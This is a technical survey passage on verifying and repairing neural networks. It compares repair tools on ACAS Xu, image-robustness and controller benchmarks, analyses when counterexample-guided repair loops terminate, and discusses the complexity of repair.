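The paper's caption gives 35 cases, but the rows for the first three tools each add up to 36. The times are also uncertain, because the appendix gives SpecRepair's median as 300 seconds.

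nRepair repaired one more case than SpecRepair and was much faster, but it changed the advisory for about one input in eight. Its method explains why. A verifier first tries to prove the property for the whole input set. If that fails, nRepair halves the set and tries each half separately. When it reaches a small region that contains a counterexample, it calculates which neuron contributes most to the violation and shifts that neuron's output. It repeats this until the verifier proves the property for the altered copy of the network. In operation, a gate sends each input to the copy responsible for its region, or to the original network if its region needed no repair.

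Dong and colleagues accept any output that the property allows and set no limit on the size of the change. They report a success rate of 98.46% on ACAS Xu and 97.51% agreement between repaired and original networks. The agreement figure also covers image classifiers, so it does not necessarily conflict with the 87.6% above.

SpecRepair's median accuracy is high, but network N₂,₇ was only 14.5% accurate after repair, even though the case counts as a success. The score error for that network is an unremarkable 0.15. Either its scores are so close together that small changes reorder them, or the accuracy figure is a mistake.

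The results provide little evidence about input-output specifications in general, because 33 of the 36 cases test property 2. Every successful repair, by any tool, is among those 33. Property 2 is also the requirement whose violations turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

No tool repaired any of the other three cases, which were property 7, property 8, and a combination of properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. On network N₂,₉, SpecRepair repaired property 2 with 99.8% accuracy but timed out on property 8 and on the combination. Because SpecRepair timed out on property 8 alone, the combined case does not show whether repairing several properties together is harder than repairing them separately.

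### Results on image robustness

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested robustness repair on 100 images of handwritten digits, using a radius of 0.03. The network had already been trained with a method for making it robust, and its accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly, was 97.8%. SpecRepair repaired all 100 cases, with a median accuracy of 96.0% afterwards. nRepair repaired 84 with 97.3% accuracy, and DL2 repaired 10 with 91.9%.

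SpecRepair and nRepair were also tested on making the network robust around several images at once. SpecRepair succeeded with all ten groups of ten images and three of the four groups of 25. nRepair failed with every group.

The ranking changed on 100 small colour photographs from CIFAR10, where DL2 repaired all 100 cases and SpecRepair repaired 88. nRepair could not run because it does not support convolutional layers, which many image networks use. Median accuracy after repair was 69.6% for SpecRepair and 61.8% for DL2. Both figures are higher than the 58.6% reported for the original network, so the extra training apparently improved it in general. Accuracy after repair therefore does not isolate any loss caused by the repair itself.

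A tool's success on one kind of specification is a poor guide to its success on the other. nRepair did slightly better than SpecRepair on ACAS Xu but clearly worse on digits. DL2 repaired 8% of the ACAS Xu cases, 10% of the digit cases and all the colour photograph cases. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suggest that DL2 did badly on ACAS Xu partly because its program always uses the cross-entropy loss, which is designed for classifiers. But besides the type of specification, the tests also differ in the networks' structure, previous training and number of inputs, and DL2's results differed more between the two image networks than between ACAS Xu and digits.

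### Solving for the weights

A tool can repair a network without retraining it by treating the weights as unknowns and solving for them. Cohen and Stricman give the specification to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. They change only a few weights and try to keep the boundaries between classes close to the original ones. The repaired network satisfies the specification by construction. The method accepts any specification in a decidable part of first-order logic, which includes far more than robustness, but they tested it only on robustness.

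The method scales poorly to large networks. Its conditions multiply unknown weights by unknown inputs, and the solver's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. Cohen and Stricman could repair networks with up to a few hundred parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

Minimal modification simplifies the repair problem by changing only the network's output layer. According to Dong and colleagues, this has limited effect on networks such as ACAS Xu, and the method corrects the network for only one concrete input at a time.

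### Editing a network with a guarantee

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a more practical way to solve for weights. If the tool changes only the last layer, the same ReLU units stay active for a given input, so each output is a linear function of that layer's weights. Suppose three hidden units return 2, 0 and 1, and a score is therefore 2w₁ + w₃. With w₁ = 700 and w₃ = 200, the score is 1600. If the score must be at most 1500, the weights must satisfy the linear inequality 2w₁ + w₃ ≤ 1500, and a standard solver can find the smallest change that achieves this. If the size of a change is measured by the weight that moves most, the solver lowers both weights by about 33.

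Extending this from single inputs to regions takes a lot of computation. If the pattern of active units is the same throughout a box, the network is linear there, and the tool only has to correct the corners. But a box has 2ⁿ corners when n inputs vary, which is 32 for five inputs and 65,536 for 16. A large box also contains many different patterns, so the tool has to divide it. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues left the 2021 method out of their comparison because, for networks the size of ACAS Xu, it could handle only regions in which two inputs vary.

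Later methods relaxed this limit. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, which accepts an input set and an output set, both convex polytopes. It changes the network's weights as little as possible while guaranteeing that every input in the first set gives an output in the second, and it can edit networks that violate properties from the verification competition.

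Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, describe ProRepair, which changes the early layers and leaves the later ones alone. They argue that large changes to the last layers often damage a network's other decisions. ProRepair works as follows:

1. Calculate linear bounds on the outputs, and use them to choose an input that probably violates the property badly.
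2. If it is a real counterexample, find a small box of values that the early layers could return for which the later layers give a permitted output.
3. Train the early layers until their values for the counterexample lie inside that box.
4. Try to verify the property for the whole input set. If this fails, divide the set along the input that most affects the violation, and repeat the process for the parts.

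The tool returns a network only if verification succeeds for every part. It accepts boxes as input sets and linear conditions joined by "and" as output sets, which covers local robustness and properties such as property 5. Property 2 joins its conditions with "or", so an engineer would have to replace it with a stronger condition, such as y₂ ≥ y₁.

Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks they tested on property 2, in 4.4 seconds on average. APRNN, a 2023 editing method that enumerates corners, repaired eight. Together with SpecRepair's results, this shows clear progress on property 2, but it adds no evidence about the other nine properties. Ma and colleagues also don't report the repaired networks' accuracy, because the training and test data are not public. Without accuracy figures, readers can't rule out that some of the networks give much worse advice than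 before. Ma and colleagues could have compared each repaired network with the original on sampled inputs, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did.

Their robustness tests do measure accuracy. When 16 pixels of a digit image could vary, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. ProRepair took less than a second and lost almost no accuracy. It also repaired 49 of 50 cases in which all 784 pixels could vary, but only within a radius of 0.001. SpecRepair's digit tests used a radius 30 times as large, on a network that was already fairly robust, so the results don't show whether ProRepair or SpecRepair is better at this task.

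Some methods guarantee requirements that a plain input-output specification cannot express. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) constrains the network's gradients, which measure how quickly its outputs change as its inputs change. Such a constraint could limit how strongly a controller reacts to a small change in speed. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) targets individual discrimination and bases its guarantee on bounds on the network's outputs.

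### Finding the responsible neurons

Another family of methods looks for the neurons that cause a fault and changes only those. CARE (2022) estimates each neuron's causal effect on the fault, then adjusts the most influential neurons using particle swarm search, as SobolBox does. CARE gives no proof, and according to Ma and colleagues it cannot repair a property over a whole region of inputs.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, follow the same plan with different tools. Their program, SHARPEN, measures how much each neuron contributed to the network's wrong output. It does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. Exact Shapley values would take too long to calculate, so SHARPEN approximates them in a single backward pass through the network.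 It selects the most suspicious layers, then the most suspicious neurons within them. An evolutionary search then tries many small changes to these neurons and concentrates on the kinds of change that work best.

SHARPEN accepts a fault rate instead of a specification (X, Y). The rate may be the share of adversarial examples that succeed or a measure of unfairness between groups. It may also be the share of inputs that trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the network. A repair succeeds if the rate falls below a chosen threshold and accuracy does not drop too much. The results are:

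- *Backdoors.* The success rate of the attacks fell by 98.73% on one image network, and accuracy fell by 0.95%. On another, the rate fell by 99.97% and accuracy rose by 4.67%.
- *Adversarial examples.* The success rate fell by 95.00% and 99.80% on two networks, at a cost in accuracy of 0.66% and 0.37%.
- *Unfairness.* The measure fell by 78.05% on average, and accuracy by 1.84%.

On the largest network, removing a backdoor took about 181 seconds, compared with more than 39,000 for CARE.

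The figures for adversarial examples are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Sun and colleagues collected examples that had fooled the original network, used some for the repair and kept the rest for testing. The repaired network resists most of the held-out examples, but a new attack on it might find others. The examples also came from a single-step attack, which is weaker than projected gradient descent. For backdoors, the method compares the faulty network with a clean version from before the attack, which an engineer who received the network from someone else may not have.

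### Repairing a controller over time

For a controller, the output that needs changing may come several steps before the failure. In the earlier example of two cars closing at 15 metres per second, the controller that waits until the gap is 20 metres acts too late to prevent the collision. A repair has to change the controller's output one second earlier, when the gap is 35 metres.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate this reasoning. Their method, ReachECO, accepts the requirement that a system starting anywhere in a given set never enter an unsafe set. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The method alternates between looking forwards and backwards:

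1. Calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach, one step at a time.
2. If some of these states lead to the unsafe set, look for other actions that would keep the system safe.
3. If no action helps, go back one step and look for an earlier change.
4. Combine all the changes so that each cell still has exactly one action. If two changes conflict, go back further.
5. Continue the forward calculation with the repaired controller.

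Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure ends, and that any controller it returns is safe, provided the model of the system is correct. If the search tries every action, it finds a repair whenever the approximations allow one. Otherwise it may return "unknown".

In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they never hit the car in front. When it was given only the definition of a collision, it took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in 12.6% of the cells. When it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. Training the controllers further with a safety reward instead changed 41.4%, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test run.

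A third task shows why sampling is not enough to decide whether a controller needs repair. A car controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. The original controller may have had a rare fault, or it may have been safe already and changed only because the verifier's approximations were too loose to prove it.

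These guarantees depend on a special type of controller and on systems with few variables. ReachECO has not replaced the methods for ordinary ReLU networks, which cannot use its cell-by-cell changes directly.

Sometimes the controller can stay the same and only its safety certificate, the proof that it is safe, needs repair. A certificate like those in the benchmark cersyve can become invalid when a new obstacle appears. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs the certificate only near the obstacle. In one task, this took 68 seconds for the first new obstacle, compared with 1,516 seconds for retraining the whole certificate. For the second obstacle, the local repair took 13.5 seconds, while full retraining did not succeed within two hours.

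### Does repairing one kind of property affect the other?

Repairing a network for either a written requirement or robustness can undermine the other. Both can happen with the braking network from earlier, which must brake whenever x is at least 0.8 and should output "continue" throughout the box from 0.72 to 0.78 around a labelled example.

Suppose a network brakes from 0.85 upwards, which passes the robustness check but violates the requirement. A repair that moves the threshold to 0.77 satisfies the requirement but fails the robustness check, because the network now brakes at 0.775. A robustness repair could then move the threshold to 0.82, which violates the requirement again. A threshold of 0.79 satisfies both, but a repair tool would find it only by chance unless both properties are in the specification.

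None of the experiments above measures how repairing a written safety property changes local robustness, or the reverse. The available measurements are indirect. nRepair's median score error on ACAS Xu is 1996, which is larger than the limit of 1500 in property 1. A repair of property 2 that moves the scores this far could break property 1, even where the advisory stays the same. SpecRepair's error of 0.1 makes this much less likely, although a network whose score is already close to the limit could still cross it.

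Limited evidence suggests that some methods work less well when they repair more properties of the same kind together. Median accuracy on digits was 96.0% after SpecRepair repaired one image and 93.1% after it repaired ten together. In Ma and colleagues' tests on colour photographs, APRNN succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts when eight pixels of one image could vary. With five images, it failed in all 20, while ProRepair succeeded every time.

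Repair methods differ in how much they improve a network's accuracy on inputs not used for the repair. Ma and colleagues repaired a network using 100 distorted images of digits, then tested it on other images. The original network classified 96.29% of normal images and 75.26% of distorted ones correctly, averaged over 15 kinds of distortion. REASSURE, which adds a small patch network for each faulty input, left accuracy on normal images unchanged and raised accuracy on distorted images only to 75.39%. ProRepair lowered accuracy on normal images to 95.60% and raised accuracy on distorted images to 88.08%.

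ReachECO's changes are similarly local. The controller stays exactly the same outside the repaired cells, so any property of a single output that held there before the repair still holds. The repair also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861 in the cruise-control task, where the safe action was often also the better one.

Christensen and colleagues describe an ACAS Xu system that checks stored table entries before using the network and leaves the network's weights unchanged. This limits side effects to the stored boxes, but the advice can change abruptly at their edges. nRepair's gate can cause similar jumps where two regions meet, so either method could create a new robustness violation while correcting another fault.

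An engineer who retrains a network or edits its weights therefore needs to recheck every property, including those the original network satisfied. This is now practical for ACAS Xu, because α,β-CROWN settled every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 competition within the time limit. For a large image network, rechecking robustness around every training image could alone take longer than the repair.

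## Does repair by counterexamples end, and does it matter which ones are found?

SpecRepair and several other tools repair a network by searching for counterexamples, changing the weights to remove them, and searching again. Boetius and colleagues proved that this loop always ends for linear models and single neurons if each search returns the worst violation, and that it can run forever when the input set is unbounded. Whether it always ends for ordinary networks with bounded input sets is still an open question. If the search may return any counterexample, the loop can run forever even for a model with one weight, although this did not happen in their experiments.

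### Repair as a problem with infinitely many conditions

The repair problem asks for weights θ that minimise a loss J(θ) while keeping f(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set X, where f is the satisfaction function. Each input adds one condition, so there are infinitely many. This makes repair a robust optimisation problem, and a common way to solve such problems is to start with a few conditions and add more as needed. Boetius and colleagues describe repair by counterexamples in the same way:

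1. Find the weights that minimise J while satisfying the conditions for all the counterexamples collected so far.
2. Find the most-violating counterexample, which is the input where f is lowest for these weights.
3. If f is at least zero there, stop. Otherwise, add the input to the collection and return to step 1.

If this loop ends, the repaired weights are optimal as well as safe. Step 1 uses only some of the conditions, so the loss it reaches cannot be higher than the lowest loss possible under all of them. If its weights meet every condition, no other safe weights can have a lower loss.

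This guarantee assumes that step 1 finds at least a local minimum. Actual tools may stop before reaching one. In the digit experiments, for instance, each removal step trained for only a tenth of a pass through the data. A network repaired this way can be provably safe without being the best possible repair.

### Why the loop ends for linear models and single neurons

If f(N_θ(x)) is linear in x and X is a box, then f(N_θ(x)) reaches its minimum over X at a corner. For example, if x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1, the function 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is lowest at the corner (0, 1), where it equals −1.

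The search in step 2 can therefore always return a corner. A box has finitely many corners, so the search eventually returns one that is already in the collection. Step 1 has ensured that f is at least zero at that corner, and f is lowest there, so f is at least zero throughout the box and the loop stops. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the loop needs at most 33 rounds. With 784 inputs there are 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and the bound is too large to be useful.

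When a model has few inputs, an engineer can skip the loop and impose the conditions for all the corners at once. Boetius and colleagues did this for the small linear models in learned indexes of 190,000 sorted numbers. These models have one input, so each property has only two corners. The resulting repair problem is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly.

When predictions had to be within 100 positions of the correct one, 72% of the models met the requirement after this repair. SpecRepair, limited to two rounds, reached 58%. Ouroboros, an earlier tool designed for such indexes, reached 30% with a limit of five rounds. The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists, apart from a small safety margin, so the other 28% of the models probably cannot meet the requirement.

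A single ReLU neuron is not linear, but its output is monotone in each input when the others are fixed. From any point in the box, one can therefore move each input in turn to one of its limits without raising f, ending at a corner where f is no higher than at the start. The earlier argument then applies, as long as the search chooses a corner whenever several points tie for the worst violation.

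This argument can fail with only two ReLU units. The sum max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) equals the distance between x and 0.5, so its minimum on the interval from 0 to 1 is in the middle. Training can move this minimum, so the worst violation may be at a different point in every round.

### How the loop can run forever

An example with one weight shows what can go wrong when X contains all real numbers. Let

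f(N_θ(x)) = max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1

J(θ) = max(0, −θ).

The best repair is θ = −1. The second term is then 1, so f is at least zero for every x, and the loss is 1.

The loop never finds this solution, because it chooses weights with zero loss whenever they exist. Suppose it starts at θ = 1. The worst violations are at x = 1 and above, where f = −1. If the search returns x = 1, step 1 can remove this counterexample with zero loss by choosing θ = 2. Then x = 2 is a counterexample, which leads to θ = 3, and so on. Every round moves θ further from −1, but no positive θ can satisfy the property, because there is always a larger x.

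Boetius and colleagues also constructed an ordinary fully connected ReLU network with the same behaviour, but only if the repair may change just a single weight. An engineer can rule out this kind of failure by giving every input a finite range, as the ACAS Xu networks already do.

With a bounded input set, the counterexamples cannot grow forever, so the example no longer works. The proof for linear models does not apply either, because a network's worst violation may lie anywhere inside the box. Later work has not settled whether repair always ends in this case. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) still describes the loop as having no general guarantee of ending.

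### When the search returns any counterexample

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which may be far from the worst. Boetius and colleagues show why this can be a problem using the model N(x) = θ − x, which must be non-negative for every x from 0 to 1. The loss is |θ|, so the best repair is the smallest θ that meets this requirement, θ = 1.

Without any conditions, the loop starts at θ = 0. Every x above θ is a counterexample, and the smallest change that removes it is to raise θ to exactly x. Suppose the search returns 1/2 − 1/(k + 2) in round k, so the first four counterexamples are 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3. After 98 rounds θ is 0.49. It approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, so all the inputs from 1/2 to 1 remain counterexamples. A search for the worst violation would return x = 1 in the first round, which sets θ to 1 and completes the repair.

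This model is linear, so the loop would always end if it used the most-violating counterexample each time. The sequence of counterexamples is also very unlucky. If the search instead took a million evenly spaced inputs and picked at random from those that still violate the property, it would need about 14 rounds on average.

A search that comes reasonably close to the worst violation also avoids the problem in practice. Suppose each counterexample is at least half as severe as the worst one. Then θ is at least 1/2 after the first round, 3/4 after the second and 7/8 after the third. After seven rounds, the largest remaining violation is below 0.01, although it may never reach zero.

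*Minimal-time nonlinear control via semi-infinite programming* (2023) gives a similar result for convex problems, which have no misleading local minima. Each round only needs to find an approximately worst violation. A loop that can stop once the violation is within a small tolerance ends after finitely many rounds, and a small correction then makes the solution satisfy every condition. With a tolerance of zero, the loop may run forever while the error shrinks towards zero. Neural network repair is not convex, so the theorem does not settle the open question.

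These results matter for the choice of falsifier because many attacks stop at their first success and, after DNNF's reduction, cannot distinguish mild violations from severe ones. An engineer can partly make up for this by running the attack from many starting points, computing the satisfaction function at each counterexample and adding the worst one to the collection. This does not guarantee that the loop ends, since all the starting points may lead to mild violations.

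A more reliable remedy is to require slightly more than the property does. If θ in the example must exceed every collected counterexample by 0.01, it rises by more than 0.01 in each round, and the loop ends within 100 rounds whichever counterexamples the search returns. The drawback is that θ may end up as high as 1.01.

The same reasoning extends to networks with bounded input sets, provided the weights stay within fixed limits. Then f changes by at most a fixed number L times the distance between two inputs. If training raises f to at least m at every collected counterexample, a new one, where f is negative, must be more than m/L away from all of them. A bounded set has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must end. Boetius and colleagues do not give this argument, but their experiments used a margin of m = 0.0001. Repair may still be slow, because the number of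 points that fit can be enormous, and the argument fails if training cannot achieve the margin.

### First-found and worst counterexamples in practice

To compare the two kinds of counterexample, Boetius and colleagues modified the verifier ERAN so that it could either stop at the first violation or continue until it had found the worst. They used SpecRepair's method to remove the counterexamples in both cases. The tests covered four kinds of network:

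- 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2;
- a digit classifier, repaired for robustness around 50 different groups of 25 images;
- a network with 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two particles will collide, repaired for robustness around 100 groups of ten inputs;
- 50 small networks from learned indexes, with limits on their prediction error.

The table uses figures from the conference talk by Boetius and colleagues to show the share of cases in which each choice was better. The remaining cases were ties or failed repairs, and running times within 30 seconds of each other counted as ties.

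| Networks | Less time: first found | Less time: worst | Fewer rounds: first found | Fewer rounds: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 97% | 0% | 18% | 79% |
| Digits | 86% | 6% | 20% | 56% |
| Particle collisions | 10% | 9% | 28% | 56% |
| Learned indexes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repair usually took fewer rounds with the worst counterexamples, as the theory suggests. But finding them took so long on the two larger kinds of network that repair was slower overall. To confirm that a violation is the worst, the verifier has to search every part of the input set, even after finding a counterexample. In six of the 34 ACAS Xu cases, repair with the worst counterexamples ran out of time after three hours, while repair with the first ones found succeeded in all 34. On digits, repair succeeded in 96% of cases with the worst counterexamples and 100% with the first ones found.

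The choice between the worst counterexamples and the first ones found made almost no difference to performance. Where every search method led to a successful repair, the median ACAS Xu network gave the same advice as the original on 99.6% of inputs with either kind. Median accuracy on digits was 97.4% with the worst counterexamples and 97.5% with the first ones found.

Repair with first-found counterexamples ended successfully in all 84 ACAS Xu and digit cases. Some repairs failed on the other two kinds of network, but Boetius and colleagues saw no unusually high numbers of rounds. They attribute all the failures to time limits or to training that could not remove the counterexamples. An endless sequence like the one in their example therefore seems unlikely in practice, although the ACAS Xu tests covered only one property.

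### Falsifiers inside the repair loop

A falsifier can do the early searches for counterexamples, and the verifier then runs only when the falsifier finds no more, as in SpecRepair. Boetius and colleagues tested this with projected gradient descent and SpecAttack as falsifiers.

On the digit network, projected gradient descent was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found more severe violations. Repair using projected gradient descent was fastest in 70% of cases, and repair using the verifier alone was fastest in 26%. A quick search can thus provide some of the benefit of severe counterexamples without a slow proof that they are the worst.

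SpecAttack gave no advantage on digits and was the fastest option in only 2% of cases. It took about as long as the verifier to find a counterexample and tended to find milder ones. Boetius and colleagues explain that SpecAttack's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a digit image has 784.

The ranking was different on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. SpecAttack was about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the whole repair sped up by much less. In some cases SpecAttack's counterexamples led to more rounds of repair, and in others they led to a network that took the verifier longer to check. A falsifier's speed alone is therefore a poor guide to how much time it will save in repair.

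Projected gradient descent generally found no counterexamples on ACAS Xu. This is probably due to the set-up, which used ten random starts per search, since a similar method in SuperSimple found most of the ACAS Xu violations in the 2026 competition.

In one case, the choice of search apparently had a large effect on the repaired network. After repair with SpecAttack, network N₂,₇ gave the same advice as the original on only 14.5% of inputs, the same figure as in the earlier SpecRepair results. After repair with the verifier alone, it gave the same advice on 99.5%. The average score errors were nearly identical, at 0.16 and 0.17, so the cause is unclear. An engineer can guard against this by checking performance after every repair and repeating the repair with a different search if necessary.

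### How hard is repair in the worst case?

The difficulty of repair depends on which weights are allowed. The Σ₂ result in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* applies when each changed weight must come from a finite list. With continuous weights, the paper places the problem in ∃∀ℝ, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether some real variables can be set so that given polynomial conditions hold for all values of the other variables.

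Polynomials appear because weights in successive layers multiply each other. With w₁ and w₂ fixed, w₂w₁x is linear in x, and verifiers rely on this. In repair, w₁ and w₂ are unknown too, so the conditions are no longer linear.

Both results put an upper bound on how hard repair can be. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is among the hardest problems in each class. Repair is at least as hard as verification, however, because verification is the special case of repair in which no weights may change.

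If each weight can take only finitely many values, an exact version of the repair loop always ends, whichever counterexamples the search returns. Each round permanently rules out the current weights because they fail on the new counterexample. But an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, which at 32 bits each allow around 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so this argument gives no practical limit on the number of rounds.

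If the conjecture about Σ₂ is true, even a perfect choice of counterexamples cannot always keep the number of rounds small. Each round involves two searches, one for weights that fit the collected counterexamples and one for a new counterexample, and an NP solver could do both. If the number of rounds were always at most polynomial in the size of the problem, repair would belong to a class that computer scientists believe is smaller than Σ₂.

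The verification step can be hard even for networks with few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where it is linear, and a simple verifier can check them one at a time. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d). For ACAS Xu this gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Modern verifiers nevertheless solve the ACAS Xu problems within two minutes, because they can rule out most regions in large groups.

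Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They proved that, under the standard assumption FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can verify networks in time equal to some function of d times a fixed polynomial in the network's size. They also proved that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the network can have any number of layers.

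Froese and colleagues' third result was that checking the regions one by one is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables. This result no longer stands as stated, because OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with algorithms whose running time grows slightly more slowly than that. The NP-hardness result and the result based on FPT ≠ W[1] are unaffected because they did not depend on the hypothesis.

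Such lower bounds may still hold in a weaker form or under a different assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many of them hold with a slightly smaller exponent under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older assumption that the new algorithms do not contradict.

For verification, a more direct replacement may come from the problem of finding k points that are all connected to each other in a network of n points. Froese and colleagues based their proof on a version of this problem, with d proportional to k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a new hypothesis under which the exponent of n in the running time of any algorithm for this problem must still grow in proportion to k. If that hypothesis is true, the exponent for verification must grow in proportion to d.

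The refutation does not make verification or repair faster in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type cannot beat the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.
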